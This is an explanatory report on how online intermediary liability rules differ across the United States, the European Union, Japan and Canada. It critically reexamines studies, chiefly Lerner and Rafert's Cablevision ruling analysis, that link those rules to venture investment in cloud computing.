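# What cross-national evidence says about liability regimes and technology innovation

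## Liability rules in the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada

A liability regime is the set of rules that determines who must pay for a harm and under what conditions. These rules can apply to a technology company when its product injures someone, as when a pacemaker fails, or when a customer uses the product to harm someone, as when a member of an online forum libels a stranger. Much of the research on liability and innovation concerns harm by users, because countries adopted different rules for it around 2000, when investors were putting large sums into internet companies. Economists, consultants and lobbyists have since compared these countries, or the years before and after a legal change, to find out whether companies attract more investment when they face fewer lawsuits.

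### Terms

An intermediary is a company that carries, hosts or finds content or goods supplied by others, such as a forum, marketplace or search engine. *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015), a study Google commissioned from the consultancy Oxera, gives examples including Verizon, eBay, Wikipedia and TripAdvisor. People harmed by users often prefer to sue the intermediary because one company is easier to find than thousands of users. A user may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, in which case the threat of damages does not fully deter that user.

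Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however much care it took, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. An online forum under strict liability would pay for every libel its members post, including those no moderator could have caught. Under negligence, it would pay if, for example, it left a complaint unopened for a month.

Legislatures have shielded intermediaries from both standards with two devices, immunity and safe harbours, which writers often confuse. Immunity protects a company from a class of claims without requiring it to take any particular step. A safe harbour protects a company only while it meets stated conditions. The usual condition is notice and takedown, which requires a host to remove unlawful material once someone has reported it. In practice, a company with immunity can ignore complaints that a company relying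 on a safe harbour would have to review.

| Place | Law | Dates | Protection for the intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 230 | February 1996 | Immunity for most civil claims over users' content, except intellectual property |
| United States | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, Section 512 | October 1998 | Safe harbour for copyright |
| European Union | E-Commerce Directive | June 2000; national laws due by January 2002 | Safe harbour for illegal content of all kinds |
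| European Union | Digital Services Act | October 2022; full application from February 2024 | The same safe harbour, with added duties |
| Japan | Provider Liability Limitation Act | November 2001; in force May 2002; latest revision in force April 2025 | Safe harbour for infringements of private rights |
| Canada | Common law of defamation | No general statute | Defences that the host must argue in court |
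| Canada | Copyright Modernization Act | June 2012; notice rules in force January 2015 | Safe harbour with notice and notice |
| Canada, United States, Mexico | Article 19.17 of the trade agreement | July 2020 | A promise between states, outside intellectual property |

### United States

American defamation law has long separated publishers from distributors. A newspaper can be liable for a libel it prints even if no editor noticed it, while a bookseller is liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a defence of the statute from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that once somebody complained, the service had reason to know and could be liable for doing nothing. The safest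 policy was therefore to review as little content as possible.

CompuServe's competitor Prodigy, which had at least two million subscribers and sold itself as a family service, moderated what its users posted. It issued content guidelines, ran software that screened posts for offensive language, and contracted with "board leaders" who could delete messages. When an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge agreed that bulletin boards generally resemble bookstores, but held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to exercise editorial control. He also dismissed the worry that every network would now stop moderating, reasoning that if customers wanted a moderated service, the market would pay for the control and the added legal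 risk.

The damages figure usually attached to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* is wrong. *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (Masnick, 2019), a paper from the Copia Institute and the trade association NetChoice, quotes testimony by Chris Cox, the congressman who co-wrote Section 230, that the court held Prodigy liable for $200 million. The court ruled on Prodigy's status as a publisher but awarded no damages. Stratton Oakmont had claimed $200 million, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), a notice from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP). The brokerage dropped the suit in October 1995, in a settlement that included a carefully worded statement of regret. The case therefore provides a claim and a settlement, but no damages award, as evidence of what liability cost an online service in 1995.

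Congress reversed the ruling within a year by enacting the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, commonly known as Section 230, on 8 February 1996. Under the statute, a court may not treat a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A court also may not hold a provider liable for removing, in good faith, material that the provider finds objectionable. The protection does not cover content that the company itself created or developed, even in part. It also does not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress excluded certain claims over sex trafficking.

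The wording left unclear whether Congress had abolished only the newspaper's liability or the bookseller's too, a question resolved in Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody advertised T-shirts joking about the attack on an America Online bulletin board and told buyers to ask for "Ken" at Zeran's home number. Zeran could not change the number because he ran a business from it. He telephoned America Online the same day, and repeatedly as new advertisements went up. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued the company for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for repeats.

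In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled against Zeran. It treated distributor liability as a type of publisher liability, so Section 230 protected a service from both, even after it received a complaint. The court's reasons were economic. If complaints could create liability, a service would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgment, across millions of posts. It would risk damages for keeping a post but not for deleting it, so it would delete. It would also stop looking for bad material, because finding it would give the service more knowledge it could be sued over. And anybody who disliked a post could create the threat of a lawsuit just by complaining. The court called the result a chilling effect, the loss of lawful and useful activity because people fear liability.

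These predictions were based on incentives. The one about deletion has some support. Oxera cites studies from several countries, and its own interviews, in which hosts removed material as a precaution after ambiguous complaints. The prediction that screening would be impossible has held up less well. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that platforms can now monitor posts automatically, that some earn money from the engagement bad actors generate, and that neither the courts nor Congress has revisited the economics since.

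Copyright follows a different rule, Section 512, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives safe harbours to companies that transmit, cache, host or link to material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps for a host. The rights holder sends a signed notice that identifies the work and its location. The host must remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the user, who may send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury. If the user does, the host restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the rights holder has gone to court. The company must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

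A company that does not meet the conditions of the 1998 Act loses its safe harbour but is not automatically liable. The rights holder still has to prove a case, which became much harder after the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A jury had awarded record companies $1 billion against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated infringement notices. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict, holding that it is not enough for a provider to know that customers infringe. The provider must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Two justices agreed with the result but objected that internet providers would now have little reason to meet the Act's conditions. Under an older doctrine, a company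 is still liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop.

No comparable statute covers trademarks. Courts made the rule, chiefly in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), where the jeweller sued over counterfeit silver sold on the auction site. A marketplace is not liable just because it knows in general that some sellers deal in fakes, but it can be liable if it keeps serving a seller after learning that particular listings of theirs are fake.

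### European Union

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 applies one hosting rule to all illegal content, including libel, copyright infringement and counterfeits. Barata summarises the rule in *Directive 2000/31/EC on Certain Legal Aspects of Information Society Services*. Under Article 14, a host is not liable for what a user stores as long as it has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal. To avoid damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the illegality, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. Article 15 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

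This is close to the position Zeran argued for unsuccessfully. The exemption protects a host from liability but does not create liability when it is lost. Whether the host then owes anything depends on the national law of each member state, and defamation law differs a good deal between Ireland and Germany.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) replaced these articles with near-copies. According to Keller and Barata in *Digital Services Act*, it preserved the Directive's key ideas and structures while adding obligations. The new Article 7 addresses the problem Prodigy faced, which American law had dealt with twenty-six years earlier. Under this article, a company does not lose its exemption merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content.

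Copyright no longer follows the common rule, at least for the largest services. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which member states had to adopt by June 2021, a platform that organises and promotes large amounts of user uploads is responsible for them unless it has made best efforts to get a licence. It must also make best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified, and after a complaint it must take the upload down and try to keep it down. Platforms less than three years old with turnover below €10 million, the kind of companies that investment studies count, have lighter duties.

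### Japan

Japan's Provider Liability Limitation Act of 2001 also applies one rule to defamation, privacy and copyright. A provider owes damages to the victim only if it could technically have stopped the transmission. It must also have either known that the post infringed someone's rights, or known of the post and had reasonable grounds to realise that it did. The "reasonable grounds" test is close to a negligence standard.

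The Act also protects a provider from liability to the user whose post it deletes, if the provider had sufficient reason to believe the post infringed someone's rights. When in doubt, the provider can forward the complaint to the user and remove the post if the user does not reply within seven days. This procedure takes little work for a small company, which has to decide who is right only if the user objects. The Act also gave victims the right to demand the sender's identity, and a 2021 amendment added a faster court procedure for obtaining it.

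A 2024 revision renamed the statute, and the new name is usually shortened to the Information Distribution Platform Act. Since April 2025, very large platforms designated by the communications ministry must offer a clear channel for removal requests, publish their removal standards, and normally tell complainants their decision within seven days. The rule on damages did not change, so the revision makes little difference to companies below the threshold.

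### Canada

Canada never passed a counterpart to Section 230. In the common-law provinces, a host that doesn't know about a libel can plead innocent dissemination, a defence also used by booksellers. The defence weakens after a complaint, and if the host still does nothing, a court may infer that it has adopted the words as its own. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada reduced the risk for some services when it held in *Crookes v. Newton* that merely linking to a libel does not publish it. Since 2001 Quebec, a civil-law province, has had a statutory rule that resembles the European one.

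In copyright, by contrast, Canada limits intermediaries' liability. The Copyright Modernization Act of 2012, whose effect on investment researchers later tested, exempts hosts from liability for what users store unless the host knows that a court has found the user's conduct infringing. The exemption does not cover services that exist mainly to enable infringement. The Act also created a "notice and notice" system, under which an intermediary must forward a complaint to the user but need not remove the material. An intermediary that fails to forward a complaint owes between C$5,000 and C$10,000, a predictable amount that is unlikely to bankrupt it.

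The trade agreement that replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020 complicates the position on defamation. Article 19.17 bars the United States, Mexico and Canada from treating an online service as the creator of its users' information when they determine liability for harm, in language taken almost directly from Section 230. But the agreement allows a country to comply through existing court doctrine, and the Canadian Parliament enacted no matching immunity, so a Canadian start-up could cite the article but would be unwise to rely on it.

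### One post and one video

Suppose an anonymous forum member writes that a named dentist was convicted of fraud. She sends the forum a letter proving the claim is false, and the forum does nothing.

In the United States, a judge would quickly dismiss a woman's suit against an online forum over another user's post. Judges apply a three-part test, which Inserra sets out: the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and somebody else wrote the content. Her suit meets all three conditions, so she would have to sue the author instead.

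In the European Union, her letter gives the forum knowledge, the forum loses its exemption after a short delay, and national defamation law then applies. Even a forum that removes comments promptly may be liable if a court decides that it was never a neutral host. Estonian courts ordered the news site Delfi to pay €320 in damages for readers' comments that it had removed on the day of the complaint, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the judgment in 2015.

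In Japan the letter has a similar effect, and the dentist can also ask a court to order disclosure of the author's identity. The forum could have protected itself against claims from both the dentist and the author by forwarding the letter to the author and waiting a week. In Ontario no statute exempts the forum from liability, so it must defend itself on the facts, and the letter is evidence that it knew about the post.

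If the same user uploads a complete feature film to a video site and the studio complains, the American site removes it, and the matter ends there unless the user objects. If the site ignores the complaint, it loses the safe harbour, and the studio must meet the demanding test of *Cox* or show that the site profited directly from infringement it could have stopped. In Europe, a large video platform should already have tried to license the film or, if the studio had supplied the necessary information, to keep it out. Smaller hosts remain under the general rule, known as the "hosting defence". Mondaq's *online platforms not expected to be a judge of online legality* describes litigation in which YouTube relied on that defence. The Japanese site faces the same test for the film as for the libel. The Canadian site forwards the studio's notice and may leave the film up.

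The ranking of the four jurisdictions depends on the type of claim. For the libel, the American forum is the safest and the Ontario forum is probably the most exposed. For the film, the Canadian site has the fewest obligations and the large European platform has the most. A counterfeit handbag would produce another ranking, and the United States would rank differently for speech, copyright and trademark claims. The United States is no longer the only jurisdiction whose rules vary in this way, since the European Union now has Article 17 and Canada treats libel and copyright very differently.

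Liability regimes differ in ways that labeling a country "strong" or "weak" on protection does not capture. Oxera separates regimes that apply one law to all infringements from those that divide them by type. It also plots liability protection and compliance cost on separate axes, because a company may do a lot of work to qualify for fairly limited protection. The kind of penalty varies too. According to Oxera, damages are the main threat in the United States, closure of the service is the bigger worry in Germany, and individuals can go to prison in Thailand. A researcher who wants to give each country a single score has to choose which business the score applies to.

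### The investor's sum

An investor cares about the law to the extent that it changes the expected return. In its simplest form, the investment is worth making if

pV − I − qL − C > 0

Here p is the chance that the company succeeds, V the payoff if it does, I the investment, q the chance of an adverse judgment, L the cost of that judgment and C the cost of compliance.

A hypothetical start-up with a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million payoff has an expected payoff of $10 million. After an $8 million investment and $0.5 million in compliance costs, $1.5 million remains to cover legal risk. If the start-up has a 2% chance of losing in court and owing a $50 million judgment, the expected judgment is $1 million and the project is worth $0.5 million. If that chance rises to 5% and nothing else changes, the expected judgment is $2.5 million and the project is worth −$1 million. The project breaks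 even at a 3% chance of losing.

Immunity pushes the probability of liability, q, towards zero for the claims it covers and adds little to the compliance cost, C. A safe harbour also lowers q, but it raises C because somebody must process the notices. It can still save money overall. In the example, a procedure that cuts q from 0.05 to 0.02 saves $1.5 million in expected judgments, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Vague law is worse than either, since the company spends on compliance and still does not know its q.

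L varies enormously. American copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully, so 334 works are enough to pass $50 million. Delfi's €320 is negligible by comparison. Lawsuits that the company wins also cost money, so immunity is valuable partly because it ends cases quickly. Inserra estimates that an early motion to dismiss costs $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes $80,000, while litigation that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. Ten suits dismissed at $40,000 each would cost $0.4 million, nearly the whole compliance budget in the example.

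But the formula probably overstates the danger to a venture investor. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested, so a $50 million judgment against a start-up that has already failed takes nothing more from them. If judgments hurt only companies that succeed, the expected cost is pqL, or $0.1 million at q = 0.02 and $0.25 million at q = 0.05, and the investment goes ahead in both cases. The original formula fits an established firm better, because a new product can put the firm's other assets at risk.

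A lawsuit can also put a company out of business before it has a chance to succeed. Oxera considers this likely, because proceedings use up a small firm's money and its managers' time. This risk lowers p, and each percentage point lost costs $1 million in the example. A 5% chance of such a suit would lower p from 0.1 to 0.095 and cost $0.5 million, but the project would still be worth funding.

Investors may also not make this calculation. Oxera interviewed or consulted twenty entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers and others, and concluded that investors were unlikely to consider intermediary liability explicitly, because user growth and revenue seemed much more uncertain. That is understandable, since if V is $90 million instead of $100 million, the project loses $1 million of value, as much as it would if q rose by two percentage points. Small differences between countries in market size or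 the price of a successful start-up can easily outweigh the effect of the law.

### How researchers look for an effect

Nobody can observe q, which is the central difficulty for this literature. Researchers can observe laws and investments, so they try to connect the two.

The crudest approach is to compare totals across countries. American internet companies raised more money than European ones and had more legal protection, but the United States also had an older venture capital industry, one language and a large single market. Each of these is a confounder, a difference other than the law between the groups or periods compared that could explain the result. Comparing one country before and after a law removes the confounders that stay constant, but not those that change over time. One of these is the collapse of the dot-com boom. The European Directive and the Japanese Act both arrived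 around then, when internet funding was falling nearly everywhere for reasons unrelated to libel law.

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change in an unaffected group from the change over the same period in a group affected by a law. Suppose funding for forums rises from $100 million to $150 million in a country that has just protected them, and from $80 million to $100 million in a neighbour that has changed nothing. The first country gained $50 million and the second $20 million, so the estimated effect is $30 million. If we assume equal percentage growth instead, the neighbour's 25% growth implies that the first country would have reached $125 million without the law, so the estimate is $25 million.

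The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can check whether their trends matched beforehand, but a match makes this assumption more plausible without proving it. The estimate can also mislead when investors can move money across the border. If the law persuades a fund to move $10 million from the neighbour to the protected country, investment rises by $10 million in one and falls by $10 million in the other, so the estimated effect is $20 million even though total investment is unchanged. A study of two countries also compares only two legal systems, however many thousands of companies are in the data, so a local boom in one country can produce the whole result.

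An event study measures how share prices moved when legal news arrived, after subtracting the movement expected from the market as a whole. If a stock normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and on the day of a ruling the market rises 1% and the stock rises 3%, the unexplained part is 1.8%. Because the window is only a few days, slow confounders such as the spread of broadband hardly matter. The method works only if the ruling surprises traders, who would otherwise have priced it in already, and if no other important news arrives in the same days. It also needs daily share prices, which start-ups do not have, so it can show how investors thought a ruling affected eBay but very little about companies that people decided not to found.

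### Venture capital as a measure of innovation

Researchers mostly study the effect on young companies through venture capital, which is money invested in such companies in return for a share of ownership. Commercial databases such as Crunchbase, which Masnick used, list the date, amount, country and line of business of each funding round, so a researcher can compare deals before and after a change in the law. Investors can react within months, whereas patents and products take years. One would also expect liability to hurt these firms most, because they are small, new and often legally untested. Finally, the data record actual investments, which are better evidence than what investors say in interviews.

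The databases record funding, which is an input to innovation. A funding round shows that someone expected a profit, but a company can raise $100 million for a copy of an existing product. Judging whether an invention was good requires other evidence, such as patent citations, product quality or later use. One giant round can also outweigh hundreds of small ones in the totals, and a country's number of deals may rise while the amount invested falls.

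Venture data exclude spending by established firms. If a liability rule led a large platform to hire two thousand engineers to build filters, the data would not show the hiring, and they might show a decline if the rule also deterred small competitors. Conversely, an immunity that moved development from big companies to start-ups would look like growth even if the total had not changed. The data also exclude founders who never take outside money, and Wikipedia, which is funded by donations.

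Venture funding does not measure harm to other people either. The ruling in Kenneth Zeran's case meant that America Online's investors paid nothing for the calls he received. Spier and Van Loo argue more generally that a platform has little financial reason to prevent injuries to people outside its network, and that the users who cause them often cannot pay. When a rule shifts the costs of those injuries from the company to bystanders, the company becomes a better investment, and venture funding can rise even without any new invention.

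## Court rulings on remote video recording and investment in cloud computing

On 4 August 2008, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Cablevision, a cable television company, could let customers record programmes on its servers. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), the Harvard economist Josh Lerner argued that the ruling had drawn hundreds of millions of dollars into American cloud computing, the renting out of storage and computing power over the internet. He and Greg Rafert, of the consultancy Analysis Group, extended the argument to France and Germany in *Lost in the Clouds* (2015). Lobbyists have since quoted this research's estimate of $728 million to $1.3 billion in added investment, and Masnick modelled his 2019 comparison of internet platforms on the work.

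### The rulings

Home video recorders were lawful in the United States because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that viewers may tape a programme to watch later. Cablevision's recorder, announced in 2006, worked the same way for the viewer, except that the hard disk was in Cablevision's building. Television and film companies sued, and in March 2007 a district court ruled for them, finding that Cablevision copied the programmes when it buffered the broadcast stream, copied them again onto the hard disk, and performed them publicly when it sent a recording to a customer.

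The Second Circuit rejected all three grounds on appeal. It held that data passed through the buffer too quickly to count as a copy. The customer who pressed the button made the recording, even though the company owned the machine. Each playback came from one customer's own copy and went only to that customer, so the performance was private. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2009, which made the ruling final.

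The Section 512 safe harbour limits liability for infringement, whereas the ruling found that Cablevision had not infringed. A start-up that only stored files its customers uploaded could already use the safe harbour, so the ruling should have mattered most to companies whose own systems made copies on command. *Under a cloud of uncertainty* (2016), a review of the law on internet video, points out that the precedent is narrow. The studios had sued Cablevision only for direct infringement, not for helping its customers to infringe, and Cablevision had given up the defence of fair use.

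French judges reached the opposite conclusion about Wizzgo, a service launched in May 2008 that recorded programmes on free television channels for anyone who asked before they began. Wizzgo argued that its own copy was temporary and that the user's copy was a private one, which French law allows if the person who makes the copy also uses it. A Paris court issued its first judgment against Wizzgo on 6 August 2008, two days after the Cablevision ruling, and four more in November. It awarded the broadcasters more than €440,000. Wizzgo closed, and its French competitors stopped offering the service.

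The German litigation was less conclusive. The broadcasters RTL and SAT1 sued two subscription recording services, Shift.tv and Save.tv, and a district court ruled against Shift.tv in May 2006 and against Save.tv a year later. An appeals court in Dresden then ruled against Shift.tv but in favour of Save.tv. In April 2009 the Federal Court of Justice set aside both appeal rulings and sent the cases back. The Dresden court decided in 2011 that Save.tv's users made their own private copies, but that the company still needed a licence to retransmit the channels, which it could not get. Both services kept running throughout the litigation.

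### Were the rulings a surprise?

Lerner and Rafert's before-and-after comparison is valid only if the rulings surprised investors. They have some evidence of this for Cablevision. The company had lost in the lower court, and press accounts described that loss as confirming what people already believed about copyright, so a complete reversal was unexpected.

They tested this with an event study of listed companies that sold cloud services, from specialists such as Rackspace to Amazon, which earned most of its money elsewhere. On 4 and 5 August 2008, the shares of 25 such companies rose by an average of 1.2% or 1.4% more than expected, depending on how one calculates the expected return. Eighteen of the 25 beat expectations. After the 2007 ruling, the shares of 22 companies had fallen by about 0.5% relative to expectations, which chance could explain.

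The 2008 result is statistically strong, but the tests may overstate its strength because they treat the 25 companies as independent observations. Technology shares tend to move together, so any other good news for the industry on those two days would have raised most of the sample's share prices at once.

Lerner and Rafert could not run such a test in Europe. In Germany they found only two borderline candidates, Deutsche Telekom and SAP, and both seem to have entered cloud computing later. They use legal commentary and disappointed press reports to argue that the European rulings came as a surprise. That argument is weakest for Germany, where investors had seen a series of conflicting judgments over five years.

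### Data and equation

Lerner and Rafert searched VentureXpert, a commercial database, for venture deals from 1995 to 2010 in companies described with the word "cloud." They found 280 companies and added 59 from published lists of cloud firms. They then removed 79 after reading their business descriptions and 17 that had no investment amounts, which left 243. These companies had received 2,009 investments from 706 funds. American companies received $5.9 billion of the money, and companies in the European Union received $242 million.

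The main analysis uses difference-in-differences, with the EU as the comparison group. It covers 2006 to 2010 and adds the deals up by quarter and region, so the 2,009 investments shrink to 40 observations, twenty for each side of the Atlantic. The equation is

Share(r,t) = β0 + β1·US(r) + β2·After(t) + β3·US(r)·After(t) + θX(r,t) + ε(r,t)

Share is the fraction of all investment in information technology (IT) companies that went to cloud companies in region r and quarter t. US equals one for the United States and zero for the EU. After equals one from the third quarter of 2008 onward and zero before. X contains GDP growth and broadband subscriptions per head, and the simplest version of the equation omits it. ε is the error term.

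In the simplest version, β0 is 1.17%, cloud's average share of European IT funding before the ruling. β1, the initial gap between the American and European shares, is 2.01 percentage points, so the American share started at 3.18%. β2, the rise in Europe, is 0.59 points. The American share rose by 3.16 points to 6.34%, so β3, the supposed effect of the ruling, is 3.16 minus 0.59, or 2.57 points.

Lerner and Rafert used the share rather than dollar totals because total venture capital investment varies widely. It fell by almost 90% between 2000 and 2002, for example, so one could learn little about any one branch of technology by comparing dollar totals across that period. But this choice greatly affects the result.

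### From $180 million to $1.3 billion

American cloud companies raised an average of $131.0 million a quarter in the ten quarters before the ruling and $184.7 million a quarter in the ten quarters from the ruling onwards, an increase of 41%. The European average rose 27%, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. If American funding had also grown by 27%, it would have reached about $166 million a quarter. Actual funding was about $18 million a quarter higher, or about $180 million over ten quarters, which is one-fourth of the lowest published estimate.

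American cloud companies raised $537 million more in the second period than in the first. The lowest published estimate of the ruling's effect is $728 million, which is more than the whole increase.

Cloud companies' share of American IT funding rose partly because total IT funding fell. Their funding was $131.0 million a quarter before the ruling, or 3.2% of the total, and $184.7 million afterwards, or 6.3%. These figures imply that total funding fell by more than 25%, from about $4.1 billion a quarter to about $2.9 billion. The regression is based on the assumption that without the ruling, cloud funding would have fallen in line with the total, apart from a small gain in share like the one in Europe. It would then have dropped to about $112 million a quarter. The estimated effect of the ruling therefore includes this avoided decline as well as the actual growth.

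The highest estimates come from regressions that measure the outcome in dollars and control for other venture funding. In the simpler of these, each dollar lost by the rest of the IT sector is associated with a loss of about five cents for cloud companies. The rest of the sector lost more than $1 billion a quarter, so the predicted level for cloud falls by roughly half.

| What would have happened to US cloud funding without the ruling | Quarterly level, from $131m before | Implied effect over ten quarters |
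|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth in dollars as in the EU | $166m | $180m |
| Same percentage growth in cloud's share of IT funding | $140m | $440m |
| Same dollar increase as in the EU | $133m | $520m |
| Same rise in share, in percentage points | $112m | $730m |
| Same rise in share, adjusted for GDP and broadband | $112m | $728m |
| Dollar regression | $66m | $1,191m |
| Dollar regression, adjusted for GDP and broadband | $58m | $1,268m |

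Lerner and Rafert published the last four estimates, and the first three follow from their averages. None of the assumptions is absurd. A general slump probably would have hurt investment in cloud computing, so the $180 million is likely too low if the ruling had any effect. But the published range covers only the bolder assumptions, and at the top of that range, the ruling accounts for more than two-thirds of the venture money that American cloud companies raised in those two and a half years.

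The range also leaves out statistical uncertainty, since $728 million and $1.3 billion are both central estimates. The standard error on the 2.57 points is 1.14 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the $728 million estimate runs from less than $100 million to about $1.4 billion.

These amounts are hard to reconcile with the event study. If the ruling added $730 million, it raised cloud funding by about two-thirds, yet it raised the value of listed cloud companies by little more than 1%. A 1.3% increase in the payoff would add only $0.13 million to the expected value of the hypothetical start-up with a one-in-ten chance of $100 million. However, a small company that sold only storage would have gained more in percentage terms than Amazon, which sold many other things.

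Venture investors also had reason to fear copyright suits because copyright owners had sued investors before. Lerner and Rafert cite the litigation over Napster, the music-sharing service. After Napster collapsed, music companies sued its backers, including the venture firm Hummer Winblad and the media group Bertelsmann, which settled EMI's claims in 2007. An investor facing such a suit can lose more than it put in, so limited liability protects it less than usual. This makes a strong reaction to the Cablevision ruling more believable, but hardly the tripling of investment that the top estimate implies.

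### The European comparison group

European cloud funding before the ruling was about 5% of the American total, and zero in some quarters, so a single quarter can change the result. One quarter accounts for $34.0 million of the $88.7 million raised after the ruling. Without that quarter, the European quarterly average falls to $6.1 million, and the 27% increase becomes a 13% decrease. If American funding would also have fallen by 13% without the ruling, the simple estimate would be about $700 million instead of $180 million.

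Removing the outlier strengthens Lerner and Rafert's finding. So does their own check, which compared medians instead of averages and raised the estimate to between $904 million and $952 million. The outlier therefore did not create their finding. But one or two deals in the comparison group can move the estimate by half a billion dollars, so the group is a poor guide to what American investors would have done.

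### The financial crisis and the growth of the cloud

Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the Cablevision ruling, so the period after the ruling coincides with the financial crisis and its aftermath. The method removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis changed cloud computing's share of funding equally in the United States and Europe. Europe's economy was hit harder, with average quarterly growth falling from 0.7% to −0.3%, compared with 0.4% to −0.1% in the United States. Adjusting for growth and broadband made almost no difference to the estimate, but GDP is a crude measure of how the crisis affected venture funds.

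A crisis could have pushed money towards cloud companies, since a business short of cash may prefer renting servers to buying them. If American businesses were quicker to start renting, cloud's share would have risen faster in the United States whatever the Second Circuit had decided.

Cloud computing was also new. According to *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2017), Amazon lowered the cost of starting and expanding a software company when it began renting out computing power in small amounts in 2006. Lerner and Rafert counter that the products Amazon and Google launched that year seem to have had little effect on American venture investment, and that later ones, such as Microsoft's Azure in 2009, may have appeared partly because of the ruling.

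Lerner and Rafert's first answer conflicts with another of their arguments. American funding did not pull away from European funding immediately after August 2008, as the economist Jonathan Haskel noted in *How does copyright law affect investment?* (2012). Lerner and Rafert explain that a venture deal takes six to twelve months to arrange, and that in 2010 companies waited about twenty months between rounds. That is reasonable, but the same delays would push the response to Amazon's 2006 launch into 2008 and 2009, the same period in which the study finds its effect.

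The sample could also exaggerate growth, because companies were chosen by searching for the word "cloud" and using lists published between 2009 and 2011. A company that rented out servers in 2006 and failed in 2007 probably never called itself a cloud company, and it would not appear on a 2010 list of firms to watch. Such omissions understate the number of companies in the early years. They bias the comparison only if they were more common in the United States, which is possible because most of the lists covered the whole industry and only one was specifically European.

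Between early 2006 and the ruling, American cloud funding was, if anything, falling slightly relative to European funding. This is some evidence that the result does not simply reflect a long-running American boom.

### Checks within the United States

Lerner and Rafert ran many further tests. In the most useful ones, they checked whether the effect was largest where one would expect it from the law. They divided cloud companies into three kinds. Infrastructure companies rent out storage, where customers might keep copyrighted films. Software companies sell finished programs over the internet and rarely store such material. Platform companies supply tools for building software and fall between the other two.

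The estimated effect was 1.17 points for infrastructure, 0.61 for platforms and 0.89 for software. Only the first two were statistically significant, which Lerner and Rafert take as support for their account. But the software estimate is larger than the platform estimate and falls short of significance only because it is less precise, and the difference between infrastructure and software is well within the margin of error. If the ruling did not affect software companies, about a third of the total effect probably has some other cause. Infrastructure did start from a much lower base, though, so its share of American funding grew faster in percentage terms.

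Another test repeated the analysis for 8,510 internet companies in general, which the ruling should not have affected. Their share of American IT funding fell by 8.5 points relative to Europe. Lerner and Rafert find this reassuring because it rules out a general boom in American internet funding. But the fall is more than three times the size of the cloud effect, so the mix of venture funding in America and Europe could evidently diverge by several points for reasons the equation does not capture.

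The comparison between judicial circuits uses only American data. Second Circuit rulings bind lower courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so cloud companies there should have gained the most. Lerner and Rafert examined 29,356 deals and estimated the odds that each was a cloud deal. After the ruling, those odds rose about twice as much in the three states as in the rest of the country.

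Converted into percentages, the coefficients imply that cloud deals rose from 1.0% to 3.7% of all deals in the three states and from 3.1% to 5.7% elsewhere, increases of 2.7 and 2.6 percentage points. The main regression compares regions by percentage points, and by that measure the circuit test shows practically no difference. Using proportional growth instead preserves the circuit result but lowers the transatlantic estimate from $730 million to about $440 million.

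Another legal difficulty is that a company's headquarters does not determine where a studio can sue it. A New York start-up with customers in Los Angeles might have to defend itself in a California court. Still, at least one company, the live television streaming service Aereo, chose its location with the ruling in mind. It set up in New York and designed its equipment to fit the Second Circuit's reasoning.

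The remaining checks mostly leave the size of the estimate unchanged but weaken its statistical significance. The simplest result is significant at the 5% level, but only at the 10% level after allowing for similarities between observations from the same quarter or for the many quarters with no investment. Counting funding rounds instead of dollars gives about 6.5 extra American rounds a quarter, so a few very large deals did not produce the effect. A test on 5,539 individual deals reports a standard error of 0.000 for its main result, but this figure is unreliable because the test groups errors by region and there are only two regions.

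### A decline from zero

For Europe, Lerner and Rafert ran the same regression, replacing the United States with France or Germany and using the rest of the EU as the comparison. They concluded that the Wizzgo judgments cost French cloud companies $2.0 million a quarter and that the German judgments cost $0.5 million.

French cloud companies raised no venture capital in the three years before the final Wizzgo judgment and $3.6 million in the two years after it. Cloud's share of IT funding rose by 0.38 percentage points in France and 2.23 points in the rest of the EU. The estimated damage is the 1.85-point difference between these increases, not a fall in French investment.

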